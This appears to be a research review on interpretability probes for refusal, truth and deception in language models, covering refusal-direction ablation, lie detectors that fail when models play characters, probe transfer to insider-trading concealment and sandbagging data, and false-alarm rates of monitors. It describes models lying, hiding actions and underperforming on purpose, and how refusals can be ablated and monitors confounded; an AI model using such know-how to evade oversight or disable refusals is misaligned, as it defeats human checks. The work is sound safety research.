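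Transfer also depends on the source language and the model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions from English and Belarusian transferred broadly, while directions from two poorly protected languages had little effect on any language. This would be expected if a difference of means captures refusal only where the model refuses. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal is largely independent of language in some architectures but not in others, where the features for harmless requests are more tied to a particular language.

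### How one decision can have several directions

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction controls refusal, while Joad and colleagues found eleven directions that differ. Both can be right, as an example with three-dimensional activations shows. Suppose the first two coordinates represent reasons to refuse, harm and missing information, and the third represents the decision to refuse. Accepted requests have activation (0,0,0), harmful requests (1,0,1) and incomplete requests (0,1,1). The directions from accepted requests to the two kinds of refused request differ, but both include the third coordinate.

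The two refusal directions are then (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), with a cosine of 0.5. Steering along either one raises the third coordinate, so the model refuses. Each direction also raises the coordinate for a different reason to refuse, which affects the wording. Ablating the first direction reduces a harmful request to (0,0,0), which the model accepts. The same ablation changes an incomplete request to (−0.5, 1, 0.5), so half of its refusal signal remains. This matches the main results of Joad and colleagues, who found moderate cosines between refusal directions. In their experiments, steering along different directions had a similar effect on whether the model refused but produced different wording, and non-safety refusals partly persisted after ablation of the safety direction.

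The steering results would also fit a model without a shared decision coordinate, in which later layers turn each reason into a refusal separately. The cosine similarities between the directions could then come from the harmless requests they share. In such a model, ablating the safety direction would leave non-safety refusals intact, but Joad and colleagues found that it weakened them, which favours some sharing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) rules out shared prompt templates as an explanation for overlap between the two refusal directions. Across 213 matched sets of prompts and six models, it reports that prompts refused for lack of knowledge and prompts refused for safety were less similar to each other at every layer than their controls were.

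The three-coordinate model is still too simple. It has a single decision coordinate, but Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that contribute to refusal separately. It also predicts that ablating a direction derived from a single kind of request would remove more refusals than Joad and colleagues usually saw. The decision to refuse is better described as largely shared but spread over several directions, perhaps because different reasons lead to a common response. The reasons and the wording are more specific.

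The evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from harmful requests and, for other kinds of refusal, from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A more direct test would train a detector on all but one kind of request and test it on the kind left out, repeating this for each kind. Comparing requests that give the model the same reason to refuse, but that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, would prevent the detector from relying on the reason alone.

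## Why a probe can miss a shared direction

When a probe fails in a new domain, either the model has no direction that works in both domains, or it has one that the probe didn't find. Failures on negated statements were partly due to probes missing a shared direction, since probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together did much better. Several experiments suggest that some lie detectors fail for similar reasons.

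### Many directions fit the same examples

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on N examples whose activations have d entries, and d is larger than N. If the weights w classify every example correctly, so do the weights w + u for any u that satisfies

u · hᵢ = 0 for every training example i

because adding u changes none of the training scores. These are N equations in d unknowns, so at least d − N independent choices of u remain. With 100 examples and 3,584 dimensions, there are at least 3,484. The resulting probes agree on all the training data but can disagree completely in a domain where the activations vary along u. Statisticians call this underdetermination.

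The penalty on large weights in logistic regression selects a single solution, which has no component along any such u. This makes the result reproducible, but the penalty is unrelated to the property of interest. If part of a shared direction lies along u, the probe gives that part zero weight.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated the problem in an image-recognition network. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Every training set was perfectly separable, and different training algorithms reached different weights. They then trained a second probe for each object, using as positive examples only images without the object that the first probe had wrongly flagged. On new images, these probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the originals. Much of the original probes' accuracy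 therefore probably comes from things that often appear with the object, such as the field around a horse.

High dimensionality also weakens the evidence from a successful probe. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover the two numbers used to generate each input almost perfectly. So a probe that works well inside one domain is weak evidence that training has organised the activations around the property.

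### Two perfect probes that disagree

More examples don't help a probe tell the true answer from the expected answer if the two match in every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but reverse it for a rival. On rival trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1.

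Jayabahu trained two such probes on Llama-3.1-8B with differently worded system prompts, then tested both under one of the wordings. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so their accuracy there could not be used to predict which would fail on rival trials. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other 0.080.

Jayabahu also used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals, which it then did every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still present.

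These better probes had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so they may have detected a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried another version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, a probe trained on stated bits scored as low as 0.282, although a new probe trained on inferred bits reached 1.000. Training on both allies and rivals removed one confounder but did not produce a general truth detector.

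### Fifteen characters who reject the facts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for confounders in published probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters who reject established facts. Five are types of people who exist today, such as a flat-earther, five come from fictional worlds, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The system prompt describes the character ("You are a staunch conspiracy theorist.") but doesn't say how to answer any question.

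Each model answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, for example, the conspiracy theorist says yes and the assistant says no. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and clearly contradicted the facts in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

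In these responses, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the character. The researchers therefore ran a second test, called shared-persona prefill. They inserted both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had written them, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell which answer was true. After this prompt, the true answer is also less likely than the false one, and it departs from the instruction to play the character.

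To find out what else the probes might detect, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

- **Likelihood:** Chat training encourages true answers, so a model usually gives them higher probability. In this test, the model first reads a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer to the next question more probable.
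- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora's view.
- **Instruction compliance:** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

They tested eight published probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. The table gives the AUROC of six of these probes on Llama.

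| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question ("Did you lie?") | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
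| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe: simple facts and instruction-conflicting answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The follow-up-question probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers shared a prompt, and the instruction-pair probe also fell below chance. The DolusChat probe barely changed, plausibly because the prompt didn't help predict the label in its training data either. It also performed well on the two Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955.

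On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on Llama. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked most of the ordinary persona responses backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that confounders explain at least part of the failures on personas.

However, the three tests do not predict which probes fail. Across the nine earlier probes on Llama, scores on each confounder test have almost no correlation with scores under the shared prompt (between −0.10 and 0.06). For example, the DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score of the nine but the highest score under the shared prompt. Nine probes are too few for a precise estimate, but something besides sensitivity to these confounders must determine how well a probe handles personas.

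### What the instruction-conflicting examples changed

Changing the training data provides better evidence. The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on simple true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and on questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. In one example, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled "Yes" as true. With that instruction, the model gives the false reply a probability above 99%, so a probe that detects likelihood or compliance misclassifies these examples.

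They changed an earlier truth probe one step at a time to see which change mattered on Llama:

| Probe | Both answers under the character's prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Bare statements, token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With instruction-conflicting examples | 0.976 | 1.000 |

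Using the activation at a different token produced most of the improvement on personas, while adding examples produced nearly all of the improvement on compliance. Both are changes to the probe, so the original failure is weak evidence that the model lacks a shared direction.

The examples mattered more on the Gemma models. Under the shared prompt, the chat-format probe scored 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4, while the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988. The new probe's training data also included another topic, chemical symbols, but leaving it out made almost no difference on Llama. So a direction learned from statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements can separate true from false answers about phrenology and astrology. This is strong evidence of a shared signal that the earlier probe missed because of its training data.

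The perfect scores on the confounder tests are less surprising because, as the researchers point out, they designed the training data to separate truth from these confounders. Some generalisation is still needed, since an instruction about brackets differs from an instruction to answer "No". The persona result is more informative because the training data contained no characters, although truth also conflicts with likelihood and compliance in that test.

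The new probe did worst on fictional characters in all three models. Its lowest score was 0.693, for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that pretraining data describe these fictional worlds so extensively that the model entangles facts about them with facts about the real world.

The three confounders do not explain one failure. On Gemma 4, the follow-up-question probe scored 1.000 when each answer had its own prompt and at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but 0.171 when both answers shared the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders remain to be found.

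The follow-up question may be responsible. A flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying, so a model playing that character may answer "Did you lie?" in character. This problem might not arise with Nora, because her prompt gives her only one odd belief and allows the reply to contradict it. When the researchers placed both answers under the assistant's prompt, the same kind of probe reached 0.991 on Llama. That result fits this explanation, but also the one based on likelihood and compliance.

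### Whose beliefs define the truth

A score of 0.328 is a failure only if the probe is supposed to follow the default assistant's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues infer those beliefs in the usual way, from five answers to each question under a neutral prompt. They count any response that contradicts those beliefs as a lie, even if it suits the character the model is playing. They do this for safety, because a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged receives the same misinformation regardless of why the model wrote it.

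A monitor based on this definition would flag a flat-earther's lines in a play, even though the user who asked for the character isn't deceived by them. A probe that follows the character's beliefs instead would miss the misinformation, but it might still be tracking the model's representation of what the character would accept as true.

Defining truth by the assistant's beliefs also assumes that those beliefs remain readable while the model plays someone else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) describes three possibilities. The model may represent a persona's knowledge only when that persona is present, it may represent each persona's knowledge in every context, or it may have one central representation, of truth or of a typical persona's beliefs, and adjust its output to fit the context. Only the first would make the assistant's beliefs unreadable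 during role-play.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that short-term role-play barely changes a model's representation of truth. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and scored false statements the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light. The scale sets the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. Even fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised these scores by only 0.05, and when challenged, the model defended 14% of the claims.

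Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, had a larger effect. This training makes a model misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. It raised scores by 0.28 for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities, and the model defended 56% of its false claims when challenged. The training may have changed the model's default beliefs themselves. The main probe tests placed statements in the user's turn, so they don't directly measure what happens when the model writes them, but placing the statements in the model's turn gave similar results.

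Longer conversations are a harder case. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using ordinary questions and "opposite day" examples, in which the user asks for wrong answers. This is much the same remedy as instruction-conflicting examples. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness, and another in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

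The probe still worked on general science questions but reversed its ranking of answers to questions about the conversation's topic. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the scores switched as the speaker changed. The scores changed much less after science-fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as a result of role-play, not a fundamental change in what the model knows.

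Conflicting instructions in the training data therefore don't make a probe reliable in every role. Whether a model is conscious has no settled answer, which makes it a poor test of factuality. The chakra conversation is better evidence. Training a probe on examples from such conversations would test whether the factual information is still there, as it was in the secret-bit game.

### Text the model did not write

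Many probes, including instruction-pair probes, learn from off-policy text, which the model under study did not write. This may introduce another confounder, because a model may process its own words differently from words it would never have chosen. Kirch and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Yoo and Skapars cite that paper for the observation that probes with strong results on familiar data are sometimes unreliable on new data.

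The persona experiments suggest that training on off-policy text doesn't always make a probe worse. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe entirely on inserted replies, and it still reached 0.980 on responses that Llama wrote itself.

They also checked whether inserted text explained the drop under the shared prompt. If it did, placing both answers under the assistant's prompt should cause a similar drop, because one of the answers is again out of place. But the ten probes' average AUROC was 0.798 under the assistant's prompt, compared with 0.676 under the character's prompt and 0.778 when each answer had its own prompt. Inserted text alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because under the assistant's prompt the true answer is also the more likely and more compliant one. Lampinen and colleagues also found similar changes whether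 they replayed someone else's conversation or had Gemma take part in its own.

A lie detector's accuracy can depend on what prompted the lie, even when the training and test data come from the same collection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on DolusChat responses with Llama 3.3 70B. The test set includes both lies that followed an added instruction to deceive and lies that arose without one. When the two kinds were tested separately, the detector identified the instructed lies almost perfectly but could barely distinguish the spontaneous ones from truthful responses.

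### Searching for the parts that transfer

A researcher can also restrict the directions a probe can use instead of changing its training examples. Yoo and Skapars tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probe on 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses from role-play scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie. With so few examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the honest responses from the deceptive ones.

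The probe was tested on three other datasets. In the first, the model reports on a trade it made and may hide its use of inside information. In the second, it has already hidden this and has to answer a direct question about it. The third concerns sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on some tasks. An ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on these datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into principal components and kept the first 100. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Probes trained directly on each target dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only these components, so the components contain enough information to detect deception in all three datasets.

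The search for a subset that transfers works as follows:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each component in turn, train a probe on the role-play data with the components chosen so far, and test it on labelled examples from the target dataset.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most, and repeat until no component raises it by more than 0.001.
4. Test the final probe on target examples that the search did not use.

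The search stopped after an average of 15, 8 and 14 components for the three datasets. The resulting probes reached AUROCs of 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to those of probes trained directly on the target. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not produce this improvement. Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists and that ordinary training fails to find it.

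The search uses labels from the target dataset, so it is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it appears. A component helps if deceptive responses lie on the same side of it in both datasets. Even if the datasets had nothing in common, about half the components would meet this condition by chance, and the search could select those. Testing on held-out examples doesn't solve the problem, since they come from the same dataset. Repeating the search with randomly shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from being able to choose components that fit the labels.

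The selected components also differ between targets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full dataset, the two insider-trading datasets had no selected components in common, although both concern the same scenario. Each shared a few components with the sandbagging dataset. Different subsets may work equally well, so this doesn't rule out a shared signal, but it doesn't support the idea of one subspace for all deception.

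A second method uses no target labels. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. One of the 19 distinguishes denying or deflecting from giving specific details.

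A probe restricted to these 19 components scored 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one from the search. On sandbagging, it scored 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variation did worse on both.

The result on the trading reports is the experiment's best evidence that the ordinary probe missed a signal the two domains share. That signal may not be deception itself, because an innocent person may also deny or deflect. Yoo and Skapars also didn't test whether removing the chosen components changes what the model does. The experiment used one model and one source dataset, and the gain on sandbagging was small, so it supports only the limited claim that some failures of transfer come from how a probe combines the available directions.

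## Why a model may form one direction or several

Better training data can help a probe find a shared direction, but it can't create one that the model lacks. Models also seem to represent some properties more generally across domains than others. Different kinds of refusal have a common core, while errors in trivia and in arithmetic appear to have little in common. The difference could come from what the model does next, from how it works out an answer, or from regularities in its training text. Each explanation has some evidence, but no experiment has varied one of these causes while keeping the others fixed, so all three are still conjecture as explanations of why properties differ. More than one could be right, since Ying and colleagues found general, partly shared and domain-specific truth directions in the same model.

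### One response to many requests

A shared signal is useful when later layers treat different cases alike. A request for malware and a request with a missing attachment have little in common, but the model should decline both. If earlier layers turn each reason for refusing into the same intermediate signal, later layers need only one way to produce a refusal. This would help explain why Arditi and colleagues could suppress most refusals of harmful requests by ablating one direction, and why ablating a safety direction also weakened other kinds of refusal.

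Errors and lies don't lead to any single action. A model that misremembers a date or drops a digit usually continues as if it had made no mistake, and a lie may be a denial or an invented citation. If the common-response argument is right, refusal should therefore have a more unified representation than error or deception. Uncertainty should fall somewhere in between, because models sometimes respond to it by saying "I don't know".

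Nobody has tested this argument directly in a language model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers some support for the response having its own representation. In the multilingual model it covers, the change in activations that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The size of the change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, so most of it appears late, although activations tend to grow with depth anyway. The results cover only harmful requests, so they can't show that other reasons for refusing lead to the same late signal.

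*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) found that training feedforward networks on several tasks led them to form representations that generalised to new tasks. By analogy, this suggests a wider version of the argument, in which a property gets a shared representation because many tasks use it, whether or not it leads to one action. A language model might use truth when it answers a question, continues an encyclopaedia article or grades an essay. If so, truth should have a shared representation too.

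### Recalling an answer and working it out

A model can check "Rome is in Italy" by retrieving Rome's country and comparing it with "Italy", but it has to calculate 37 + 15 before it can check "37 + 15 = 52". Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, which is consistent with this difference.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes a checking process that seems specific to numbers. In four small models, certain attention heads respond strongly when the digits of a calculated result match the final answer, or when they don't. Because these heads compare digits, they don't help check non-numerical facts such as the capital of Australia. Altering the activations of a few of these heads made the models better at detecting errors that appear in both the calculated result and the final answer.

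Different processes can still write their results along the same direction. The arithmetic probe's score of 0.96 on simple facts suggests that this happens, at least for easy sums. Differences in computation explain why the signal appears at different depths better than they explain why the directions differ.

Similar computation does not guarantee a single direction either. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) computed separate truth directions for 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, in 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. All 33 relations involve facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, yet the directions differed from relation to relation. The cosines between the directions followed a similar pattern across models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for noise.

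The directions for some relations conflicted in sign. If the product of the pairwise cosines of three directions is negative, no choice of signs makes all three point roughly the same way. This happened for 2% of triples in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 31% in OLMo-2-1B. Part of the conflict is probably noise, because OLMo separated true from false reasonably well for only 13 of the 33 relations.

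Vicidomini also reports that a single axis performs much worse on mixed material. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.79 on one collection of facts but 0.64 when the material also included questions about common misconceptions. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.85 and 0.84. Vicidomini attributes the gap to the probe's ability to combine directions. However, a linear probe is itself a single direction, so the gap shows that the axis was a poor choice for the mixture and that another single direction works better on it.

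### How a truth direction can form in training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation. It proposes that in the text models learn to predict, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises one claim as false can then better predict the next.

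They checked the premise on labelled news articles. About 2% of the events with a definite label were negative, and two events from one article were both negative about twice as often as chance would predict. A negative label means that the text presents the event as not having happened, so this is only indirect evidence about false claims.

Their toy model makes the rest of the argument precise. Each training text consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that has memorised the facts and can also tell whether the first pair is true saves, on average,

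H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. A one-layer transformer can make this saving as follows:

1. From "France", the attention layer passes on a positive component for the answer "Paris" and a negative component for "France" itself.
2. From "Paris", it passes on the reverse, a positive component for "France" and a negative one for the answer "Paris".
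3. At "Japan", the layer adds these together. After a true pair they cancel. After "France Rome", components for France, Italy, Paris and Rome are left over, which makes the activation longer.
4. A normalisation step then scales every activation to the same length. This shrinks everything else in the activation more after a false pair than after a true one, including the component that promotes "Tokyo".

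For example, suppose the four leftover components each have length 1 and are at right angles, so together they have length 2. If the rest of the activation also has length 2, the total is √8, or about 2.8. After normalisation, the rest is 29% smaller than it would be after a true pair. The model is therefore less confident in "Tokyo", which is the right adjustment for an unreliable text. Normalisation also creates a linear direction, because any component that starts out the same in every text, such as the one marking the token's position, is now larger after true pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model with this structure has a linear separator at the first attribute only with normalisation.

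When all the parameters of a one-layer model were trained on 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, went through the same two phases. When every training text was true, the one-layer model with all parameters trained never formed a truth direction.

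Llama-3-8B behaves as the account predicts in two respects. When a statement about someone's language followed two false sentences, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely than when it followed two true ones. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Neither result shows that Llama's truth direction arose through cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as a proof of concept.

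### Many relations at once

Each of these small models learned a single relation, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave transfer between relations to future work. Their results therefore explain how one truth direction can form, but not whether a model would use the same direction for capitals, birthplaces and sums.

It is plausible that different kinds of falsehood share a direction under this mechanism, because normalisation depends only on the length of the remaining vector, so a mismatch in any relation would have the same effect. How much sharing helps the model predict text is less uniform. A false claim about vaccines may well predict a false claim about the Moon landing, but it probably does little to predict whether a sum in the same text is right. On this account, two kinds of falsehood should share a direction to the extent that they occur together in training text.

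The toy model also treats the most frequent answer as the true one, which is not always the case in real text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, the models gave the correct completion 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from matching the training frequencies. When the errors followed a learnable false rule, the correct share fell from 5 points above the matching level to 7 points below it. Krestnikov measured outputs, not activations, but the result suggests that coherent falsehoods can compete with the truth in a way that random errors can't.

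*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models by putting obviously true and obviously false claims in the prompt, then asking about surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance jumped back and forth during pretraining, so models don't steadily learn to separate what is true from what sounds true.

Fine-tuning data also affect whether models develop similar directions. Earlier work found that models that became broadly misaligned after training on different harmful datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that this holds among datasets in a chat or advice format, but that directions from these datasets have low and sometimes negative cosines with directions from code datasets. Ablating an insecure-code model's direction in another model increased the second model's misalignment.

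### Capability and negation

A model's capability may also affect whether it forms one direction or several. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B.

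Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that failures on negation come mainly from the model, not the probe. The trend is clear, but they count a probe as a success even if its AUROC is 0.51, barely above chance. The choice of layer may also matter, because they used layers 12 and 13 in the 8B models, where the results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that transfer to negated statements is still close to chance. The models also differ in their training data, so the trend doesn't show that capability is the cause.

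Even if the trend holds, it could have several explanations. A stronger model may finish processing "not" earlier, or it may have been trained on enough text to make a shared representation worthwhile.

### Directions that shift with context

A direction shared across topics can still change its meaning within a conversation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how earlier sentences affect truth probes. They gave models school science questions with a proposed answer, sometimes preceded by relevant facts. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without such facts gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after facts that supported them, and 0.24 after facts that contradicted them.

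That sensitivity is desirable, but irrelevant text also changed the scores. For probes trained without context, unrelated sentences or random characters often had about as large an effect as the relevant facts. Training on examples with context reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that size. An unrelated sentence could be evidence of how reliable a text is, as the co-occurrence account suggests. Random characters provide no such evidence, so part of the effect is probably disruption.

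Schouten and colleagues also moved Llama-2-13B's activations for a supporting fact away from truth. This lowered the probability of the answer the fact supported by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability of contradicted answers. The model therefore seems to use one statement's position along the truth direction when it evaluates another statement.

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B closely match the model's own answers. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The model seems to represent what this speaker would say about this subject, which fits the role-play interpretation. A single signal for "this text is unreliable" would have affected both groups of questions.

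The factuality scores changed less in the 12B version and only slightly in the 4B version. Larger models may therefore represent truth more consistently across grammatical forms but adapt that representation more to the conversation. Steering also became less predictable, and the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Wrong examples don't always have this effect. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B exam questions preceded by five worked examples, and their probes had almost the same AUROC whether all five were correct or three were wrong. But AUROC doesn't change if every score drops by the same amount, so the wrong examples may still have lowered them all.

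### A category the model may not need

All these explanations assume that "truth" or "deception" is a single thing that a model could represent. These are human categories, and training does not necessarily lead a model to group cases as people do.

Smith and colleagues describe three cases that a benchmark might label as lies. In one, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and Gemini kept claiming this so persistently that they think its belief about its identity had changed. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent who hides a security breach, and wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture. In the third, a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon asked Gemma 3 27B to answer a question with a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then said it had done so deliberately. These look like a changed belief, a piece of fiction and a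 compromise between two instructions. If the model processes them differently, one direction may not cover all three.

A similar doubt applies to belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* applies its uniformity requirement only to a single, unified representation of belief, and notes that many accounts of belief need no internal representation. A model could answer consistently across subjects without one truth direction.

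The objection is stronger for deception than for truth. Transfer of 0.99 between definitions and empirical facts is hard to explain if the model has no common category for them. Human writing also contains many liars, so representing lying as a concept should help a model predict it. But if that representation tracks only the role of a liar, this could explain why the detectors of Cooney and colleagues improved with model capability on lies that models were prompted to tell, but mostly did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell.

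### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Transfer | Geometry | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common response | Good between cases that lead to the same action | Directions converge in later layers | Ablating the shared direction weakens the response for every reason |
| Different computation | Good between tasks that use the same process | Directions differ by process and appear at different depths | Disabling one checking process removes the signal for only some tasks |
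| Co-occurrence in training | Good between falsehoods that often appear together | Directions align more the more often the falsehoods co-occur | Changing the truth signal for one statement changes confidence in others of the same kind |
| Human category | Uneven, and poorly predicted by human labels | Clusters cut across labels such as "lie" | Steering changes something narrower, such as the role the model plays |

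Researchers could test the common-response argument by fine-tuning two copies of a model to decline requests for the same set of reasons. One copy would always give the same reply, and the other would give a different reply for each reason. If the common response creates the shared direction, the first copy should have a more unified direction than the second, even though both copies get the same requests and need the same computation to assess them.

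Vicidomini has registered a test of whether computed truths fit the pattern of recalled ones. The test compares true statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" with false ones such as "2 − 2 = 4". Vicidomini predicts that arithmetic will fit the pattern, but less well than recalled facts do. An arithmetic direction at right angles to the others would suggest that the pattern is specific to stored facts, although arithmetic also differs from those facts in subject and format, which could explain the result. A cleaner test would train a model to memorise the answers to some sums and have it calculate others of the same difficulty. If computation matters, a probe trained on recalled facts should work better on the memorised sums than on the calculated ones.

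Extending the toy model to two relations would test the co-occurrence account. In one set of training texts, a false statement about a capital would make a false statement about a birthplace more likely. In the other set, statements about the same relation would still tend to be true or false together, but the two relations would be independent. If only the model trained on the first set formed a shared direction, that would support the account. If both models formed one, the cancellation mechanism would be enough to produce it without co-occurrence across relations.

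The human-category objection is harder to test, because almost any uneven pattern of transfer fits it. Researchers could test it by grouping false statements according to their activations alone, then using those groups to predict transfer on new examples. If the groups predict transfer better than human labels for the motive or type of lie do, the labels are probably the wrong way to divide false statements.

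## What this means for monitors

A probe only has to rank examples, but a monitor needs a threshold for flagging conversations. Operators choose that threshold before they see the traffic, real cases are rare, and the inputs and the model may change after the monitor is built. An accurate probe can fail under these conditions even if its direction is shared across domains.

### Rare cases and false alarms

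Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor catches half of the bad ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor flags 50 bad conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to find those 50.

Using several specialised probes can increase false alarms. If the service runs ten probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and reviews every conversation that any of them flags, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, assuming the probes' errors are independent. This gives about 96,000 false alarms. The rate would be 10% if no two probes flagged the same harmless conversation, and 1% if they all flagged the same ones. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the service has to run each probe at 0.1%, where it catches fewer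 of the cases it was built to detect.

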